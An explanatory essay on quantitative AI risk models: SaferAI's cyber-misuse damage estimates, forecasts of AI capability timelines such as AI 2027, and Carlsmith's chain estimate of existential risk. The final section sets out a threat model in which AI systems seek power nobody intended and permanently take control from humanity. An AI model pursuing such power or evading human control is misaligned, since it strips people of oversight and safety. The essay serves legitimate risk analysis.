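SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published three linked papers in 2025 with co-authors from other institutions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that an AI system's score on a capability test is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a procedure for building risk models, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

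The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI chose them by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change much with AI. All nine use the same formula: number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

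In the scenario that SaferAI documents most fully, a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts files, and demands a ransom. SaferAI first estimated the yearly damage without AI, mostly from statistics a few years old.

No one publishes the number of such gangs, so SaferAI split that input further. It started from an estimated 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that about 200 of them are ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that remaining group get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs. Lower and higher percentages gave a 90% range of 1 to 40. A lognormal with that range would have a median of about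 6 and a peak just below 2, so it would not match SaferAI's belief that 10 is the most likely number.

SaferAI estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. It got 150 from the working hours of a ten-person gang, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to keep going. It chose 200, with a 90% range of 75 to 500. The second method assumed that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished model puts the success rate at 6.4%. At that rate, the second method gives about 550 attempts, above the top of the range. Anyone can find this mismatch because SaferAI published its reasoning. They couldn't have found it if SaferAI had published only a single estimate of total damage.

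For the probability of success, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics". It kept a tactic only if failure there would stop the attack. It left out evading the company's defences, because the probabilities of the other steps already reflected that obstacle. Two more tactics, scouting for targets and preparing tools, got a probability of 100%. Nine uncertain steps remained:

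| Step | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the software flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
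| Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, 6.4%. The average damage is $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom (an average ransom of $550,000 multiplied by the 30% of victims who pay). The expected loss is then 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $800,000, or $102 million a year.

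This $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, which gave wrong answers in the first section. SaferAI labels it a simple multiplication and uses Monte Carlo sampling for its main results.

### Asking experts what AI changes

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI system of a stated ability. It measured ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

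SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. This one scenario had ten inputs, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to answer about 50 questions. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

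One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the earlier figure. Another gave the same answer for every difficulty level. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

SaferAI did not have the resources to repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated answers, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. One human expert reviewed all the simulated answers for implausible values. The simulated experts also agreed with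 each other more than the human experts did, but their opinions were not independent, because one language model played all five.

SaferAI next fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. For quantities it used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b, with a most likely value m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, so it can't produce the extreme draws that dominate the mean of a lognormal. The maximum excludes absurd values, but it can also exclude losses from a real disaster.

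In each Monte Carlo draw, the software picks one expert at random and samples every input from that expert's distributions, so the final result is a mixture across experts. This keeps a pessimist's answers together. If each input came from a different expert, one expert's optimism about one step could cancel out another's pessimism about the next. The method only partly accounts for dependence between inputs, because it still samples each expert's inputs independently.

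### What the models found

SaferAI compared three levels of AI: none, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves all the test tasks. The middle level is already out of date. It corresponds to solving 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers produced these yearly damages:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
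|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million for attacks without AI is a product of best guesses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. For a fair comparison, SaferAI divides the simulated mean with AI by the simulated mean without it. On that measure, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a minority of very costly draws dominated the mean, as in the invented example.

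In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher expected damage with the 2025 systems than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of getting caught and attackers' limited infrastructure.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, expected damage went down. One possible explanation, which the simulated experts gave, is that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. SaferAI also found that the simulated experts had often given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the mean. The same thing happened in the invented example, where the second author's mean dropped by more than three-quarters without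 any change in the medians. At least some of the apparent decrease therefore comes from how the language model writes ranges.

The breakdown by step may be more useful than the totals, because a company could use it to decide which defences to strengthen first. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' answers made gaining administrator rights a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers using 2025 systems. However, the two steps are close. Without AI, the most likely chance of success was 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading through the network, so by those values alone, spreading was already harder. The range for gaining administrator rights extends down to 25%, which presumably lowers its average.

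### Stated limits, and the case against splitting

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and has not yet tested the models against records of real attacks. It treats the inputs as independent and assumes that defenders don't improve as attackers get better AI. It also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards built into an AI system. The test tasks sometimes have little to do with the step the experts are judging. For example, the experts had to judge ransom negotiations partly from an AI system's skill at cryptography puzzles, because neither of the two tests used covers persuasion. Damage per attack probably has a long upper tail, and SaferAI doubts that experts can account for rare disasters when they give a range for the average.

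Experiments in which people attempt attacks with and without AI would provide better evidence for some inputs. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes such a study at RAND, a US research institute. These studies are expensive, can't recruit a major state's spies, and measure only AI systems that already exist. For these reasons, SaferAI relies on expert judgement, as nuclear regulators do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests that later risk models could depend less on expert judgement.

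A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI system and asked them for the total damage. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack, or for companies spending more on defence once losses mount, while a fixed multiplication leaves out both. The commenter also distrusted the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every input but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the organisers chose.

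SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people asked only for a total might each imagine a different attack. It cited older research in which splitting a question improved estimates, but conceded that the gain might be lost when the model recombines the answers. It also argued that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from. As a precedent, it pointed to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety for the US regulator. The study drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly disowned it in 1979, but it had identified seemingly minor failures as the main source of accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with failures of that kind. The commenter thought the comparison weak, because a reactor model contributes much more to the estimate than a model that multiplies four expert guesses.

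Few other models exist to compare with SaferAI's. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, another AI policy research group, models attackers who use AI to develop self-spreading, data-destroying software like WannaCry and NotPetya. It also notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm.

SaferAI would like to ask for estimates of both the parts and the total, and use the direct estimates of the total to find unrealistic parts of the model, but it hasn't had the time or money. For a small model, this check takes almost no extra work if the modeler writes down a range for the total before running the code. If the modeler in the invented example had expected $50 million to $200 million, the output of $185,000 to $540 million would show that the direct guess was overconfident, the input ranges are too wide, or the formula leaves out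 something the modeler knows.

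## Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability

SaferAI's damage models take the ability of the attackers' AI as given. Using one to forecast damage in a particular year also requires an estimate of when AI systems will reach that ability. Most published estimates build on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI systems try the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to each system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For example, a system with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

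### Counting the doublings

METR's measurements since 2019 roughly fit a trend in which the time horizon doubles every few months. If the trend continues, a forecast needs only three inputs: the present horizon, the horizon that counts as the target, and the time per doubling. Each doubling multiplies the horizon by 2, so N doublings multiply it by 2<sup>N</sup>. Setting 2<sup>N</sup> equal to the target divided by the present horizon gives N = log<sub>2</sub>(target / present), and therefore:

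time needed = log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon / present horizon) × doubling time

Going from 15 hours to 120 hours takes three doublings, or one year at four months per doubling.

Hurford's *agi timelines*, a model by the forecaster now known as Peter Wildeford, puts a distribution on each of the three inputs with squigglepy, so it produces a spread of dates instead of one. A bare version of the same idea, with ranges assumed for illustration, fits in a few lines:

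```
import numpy as np
import squigglepy as sq

present  = sq.sample(sq.to(10, 20), n=10000)     # hours
target   = sq.sample(sq.to(167, 2000), n=10000)  # hours
doubling = sq.sample(sq.to(3, 7), n=10000)       # months
months   = np.log2(target / present) * doubling
```

The target ranges from a month of full-time work (167 hours) to a year (2,000 hours). The three lognormals have medians of 14.1 hours for the starting point, 578 hours for the target and 4.58 months for the doubling time. Reaching the target therefore takes 5.35 doublings, or 5.35 × 4.58 = 24.5 months. Monte Carlo sampling gives nearly the same median, with a 90% range of roughly 13 to 41 months.

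Moving one input at a time across its 90% range, with the other two at their medians, shows where the spread comes from:

| Input | Months needed |
|---|---|
| Present horizon, 20 down to 10 hours | 22 to 27 |
| Target horizon, 167 to 2,000 hours | 16 to 33 |
| Doubling time, 3 to 7 months | 16 to 37 |

The present horizon matters least of the three, although it is the only one that anyone can measure directly. Halving it adds one doubling, or about four and a half months.

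### Updating the inputs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so horizons for later models have to be estimated indirectly. Naam's critical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) cites one such estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to get 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available.

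METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses 4 months for one forecaster and 4.5 months for another.

With the same target, a present horizon of 16 to 40 hours and a doubling time of 3 to 6 months, the median falls to about 19 months and the 90% range to about 10 to 32 months. Counting from November 2026, the median date is mid-2028. The 16-hour limit has little direct effect on this estimate because the present horizon has so little influence. Its larger effect is to make the doubling time less certain, because nobody can see whether the most recent doublings were faster or slower than earlier ones.

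A forecast also has to use the same success rate for the current time horizon and the target. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Mythos Preview has a time horizon of about 4 hours at an 80% success rate, at most a quarter of its horizon at 50%. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability at the target therefore has to wait for at least two more doublings than one who accepts 50%.

A harder problem is that the horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam estimates a much larger gap between METR's tasks and work inside AI companies. From figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI, Naam finds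 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist might finish the same task in as little as a tenth of the time. A starting point 33 times lower adds five doublings, or about 21 months, which more than doubles the forecast if the target stays the same. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that is right, the slower growth matters more than the lower starting point, because it makes every remaining doubling take longer.

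### When each doubling takes less time than the last

So far the doubling time has been uncertain but constant. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the next takes 0.9d, the one after that 0.81d, and so on. The total for N doublings is

time = d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>N−1</sup>)

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying it by 0.9 shifts every term along by one place, so S − 0.9S leaves only the first term of one series and the last of the other, 1 − 0.9<sup>N</sup>. Dividing by 0.1 gives S, and

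time = d(1 − 0.9<sup>N</sup>) / 0.1

The median inputs of the original example, d = 4.58 and N = 5.35, now give about 20 months instead of 24.5. That is a modest change, about as large as the effect of the whole range for the present horizon. But 0.9<sup>N</sup> shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the total can never exceed d / 0.1, or 10d. With these inputs, no target takes longer than 46 months, however distant it is:

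| Target, in working time | Doublings from 14.1 hours | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.6 | 16 | 14 |
| 1 year | 7.1 | 33 | 24 |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 48 | 31 |
| 1,200 years | 17.4 | 80 | 38 |
| 1 million years | 27.1 | 124 | 43 |

At that point the choice of target hardly matters, because the forecast dates for a target that needs ten years of work and one that needs a million years are only a year apart.

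Growth could also slow down. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the same reasoning gives d(1.1<sup>N</sup> − 1) / 0.1, and the ten-year target takes 78 months, compared with 48 under constant growth and 31 under accelerating growth. Varying the most influential input, the doubling time, across its 90% range of 3 to 7 months gives 31 to 73 months under constant growth. The choice of curve therefore changes the answer slightly more than that input does, and widening the input ranges does not capture this uncertainty. The 10% is also a guess. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the longest possible wait is 92 months, and if each is 15% shorter, it is 31.

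### The AI 2027 simulations

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at everything. In one of its appendices, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" for internal use. They define this as an AI system of which the company could run 30 copies per research engineer on 5% of its computing power, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. They give 80% ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which are somewhat narrower than 90% ranges for the same beliefs.

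Their simpler simulation extends METR's trend. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes, with no range | Same |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of constant, accelerating or slowing growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
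| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

"Accelerating" here means the 10% rule from the previous examples. Lifland thought a six-month target would be enough if the tasks resembled real work and METR had timed the best people. He raised it to ten years because METR's tasks were tidier than real work and the people it timed were less expert. Ten years is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, which takes 73 months at a constant pace and 37 with acceleration.

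The simulation adds a separate speed-up to all three growth curves as AI systems begin to help with AI research. This speed-up increases steadily until the superhuman coder arrives, when research on better algorithms runs 8.5 times as fast (Lifland's median) or 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic's).

The other simulation, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI systems will match the best human on five of those problems, then add up the gaps that remain between doing well on the test and doing the job. They measure each gap in months of progress at the pace of 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates:

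| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
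| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The median of each total is higher than these sums because every gap has a long upper tail. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI helping with the research.

Most of these numbers come from judgement and a little arithmetic. For the feedback gap, Lifland started with 1 to 18 months, multiplied by 2 to 10 because the test captures only part of the problem, and multiplied again by 10% to 50% because earlier steps would already have closed most of the gap. He asked a chatbot for the product, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought it looked about right. If the three factors are independent lognormals with those 80% ranges, the product is about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4 months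 instead of the 6 implied by the chatbot's range.

The results of April 2025, as medians with 80% ranges:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

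The last row allows for everything outside the models, such as wars and recessions. Both main forecasters moved their dates later than their simulation results.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the text and the code line by line. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most of all to the accelerating curve. Solving the 10% formula for the horizon h at time t gives

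h = h<sub>0</sub> (1 − 0.1t / d)<sup>−6.58</sup>

where h<sub>0</sub> is the starting horizon. At t = 10d the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months, and for later dates the formula returns meaningless complex numbers. This does not rule the curve out as an approximation over a few years, as titotal acknowledged, but a curve with such odd behaviour needs good evidence behind it.

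A Reddit user had already found that starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes left the most likely arrival date in the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The new starting point is 36 doublings further back, which would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. Under the 10% rule, Lifland's ten-year target moves from 37 months away to 45.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast now includes a reply to this point. Lifland argues that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration, because the case for acceleration is strongest at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means the two inputs should change together, and the original code let a user change one without changing the other. A May 2025 revision partly fixed this by making acceleration more likely as the horizon grows.

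As evidence for acceleration, Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that METR's trend had been faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. They also thought that a person who can do a one-month task needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two takes more. Elsewhere in *AI 2027*, titotal found the claim that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each stretch covers about six doublings, and 0.9<sup>6</sup> is about a half, so the claim fits the 10% rule. titotal doubted the claim, especially for AI systems that learn from examples, since tutorials for week-long jobs are much easier to find than tutorials for year-long ones.

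To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The critique also found places where the text and the code did not match:

- The text fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The code never uses that fit. Each forecaster typed in a range by hand, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. (titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on finding the typed-in ranges in a table elsewhere in the text.)
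- A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model at all, and its caption gave the shrinkage per doubling as 15% instead of 10%.
- Run backwards, the formula for AI's help with research implies that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%.

The last mismatch came from a bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast, only the extra 0.1 should grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole 1.1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months. It also explains the strange result for 2022, because the buggy multiplier drops below 1 when projected back in time, while the correct one approaches 1 as the extra part shrinks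 towards zero.

Lifland replied to the critique within days, speaking for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for the errors and agreed that the shared graph did not represent the model. They dropped one argument for acceleration and promised to make clear that even the "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. But they held that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility, still with a probability of roughly 25% to 40% in the revised simulations. They considered their model the least bad one available, and where no data existed, they preferred an explicit guess to omitting a factor they thought important.

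The two sides disagreed more about how much a model built from guesses is worth than about the facts. Readers who share Lifland's intuitions can use the simulation to see what those intuitions imply, but the formulas give other readers little evidence beyond the intuitions themselves. Since December 2025, the forecast has carried a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

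By then, Lifland had already moved his medians more than a year later in a May 2025 revision, which responded to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The median of the trend-based simulation moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and that of the benchmarks and gaps simulation from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other without any new data about AI.

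### Very short doubling times

Another commenter argued that the lognormal distribution of doubling times gave too much probability to extremely fast growth, and proposed the inverse Gaussian, which also has only positive values and a long upper tail. Lifland compared the two for the range of 2.5 to 9 months, using the same mean and variance, and found hardly any difference.

The commenter then narrowed the objection to the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, which uses a much wider range, 0.5 to 18 months, for the doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench. The change from one range to the other has an odd effect:

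| 80% range of the doubling time | 10th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 9 months | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 to 18 months | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The forecasters expected slower growth when judged by the mean, but faster growth when judged by the median. In a tenth of the draws, the horizon doubles in two weeks or less. If growth also accelerates in such a draw, the horizon reaches any target, however high, within five months. A forecaster who widens a range to express ignorance may not realise that this creates a sizeable chance of near-instant progress.

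The problem comes from the width of the range, though, so changing the distribution's shape would not solve it. By the commenter's own figures, an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has an even shorter 10th percentile, 0.44 months.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both simulations with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. The group attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

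The new model makes the time horizon depend on "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading model, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. A fixed doubling time in months doesn't allow for the trend slowing down or speeding up. As Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, companies can't keep increasing their spending and research staff at the present rate for long, which would slow the trend, while automated research could speed it up.

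Lifland now puts a 90% probability on accelerating growth, up from 45%, but his estimates of how strongly it accelerates span a wide range. If each doubling is only 1% easier than the last, the result is almost the same as with constant growth. His main argument is that AI will one day beat the best people at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then stay above 50% however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite, and growth at a constant doubling rate never reaches infinity. This argument makes some acceleration plausible eventually, but it doesn't help much with the date. Lifland names the shape of the curve as one of the method's two biggest weaknesses, along with the fact that people disagree wildly about what horizon amounts to full automation.

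The group also changed its milestone to the "automated coder", an AI system that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's reasons included new METR results and shorter estimates of the doubling time, previously 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

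By August the AI Futures Project had found two alternatives to the time horizon. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version is the doubling formula again, applied to the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months:

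log<sub>2</sub>(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months

That points to spring 2028. The advantage of this method is that people have a clearer idea of what uplift full automation would bring than of what horizon it requires. Its weakness is the present value, the input that mattered least before. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's uplift, based on a METR study, is 1.04, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 on average in an internal survey. With the other two inputs unchanged, those values give 44 and 13 months, respectively.

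All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose them before seeing any results, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand to allow for mistakes in its structure. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting work in August, reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by 2035 to 80%. Lifland added some time to the model's forecast for unknown flaws, though less than he had in 2025.

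The most recent update came on 10 November 2026, after METR investigated the pace of work inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary of METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the fastest version of their model.

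To take the news into account, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched it. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The median date was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore further acceleration, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

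The filtered result deserves less trust than the footpath result. It comes from the few futures in which a model that had just failed happened to be right, and Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why the model had failed.

All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, giving even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. These dates aren't directly comparable with the earlier medians for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone.

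The new forecast relies heavily on one report about one company, and Anthropic had METR remove parts of that report before publication, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

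## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe as a chain of steps

Even if we knew when the first superhuman AI researcher would arrive, we wouldn't know whether such systems would go on to do lasting harm. Researchers usually estimate the chance of that with a chain model. They list the steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Most of the published estimates derive from one chain that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

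### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity. The systems in this scenario outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

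His original probabilities, for the period up to 2070, were:

| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
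| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is the probability that AI takes over given that misaligned systems already exist and have done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall probability of takeover. Because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The probability that A and B both happen always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the same rule extends to six steps.

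Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Modest increases in several steps are enough to double the total. If timelines and high-impact failures each go from 65% to 75%, incentives from 80% to 92%, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment each from 40% to 46%, the product is 10.4%. The timelines step also looks low now. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or soon after would presumably put it close to 100%, which raises the original product to 7.9% if the other steps stay the same.

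He warned that the probabilities are subjective and the claims they apply to are imprecise. He also wrote that there are many other reasons to worry about AI, including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe, so the 5% is not an estimate of the total risk.

How to divide the argument into steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument but has separate claims for AI systems developing the wrong goals and for their seeking power to achieve them, which Carlsmith combines in his alignment step. Someone who gives the combined step 40% ought to give the two claims probabilities that multiply to 40%, such as 63% each. But a person who is unsure about both claims might give them 50% each, which multiplies to only 25%.

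### A survey and 5,000 simulated forecasts

Carlsmith's table has a single number for each step. For a 2022 contest, the health economist Alex Bates examined what happens when those numbers are uncertain. The contest was run by the Future Fund, another grant-maker, which offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if AI with human-level general abilities (AGI) is built. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

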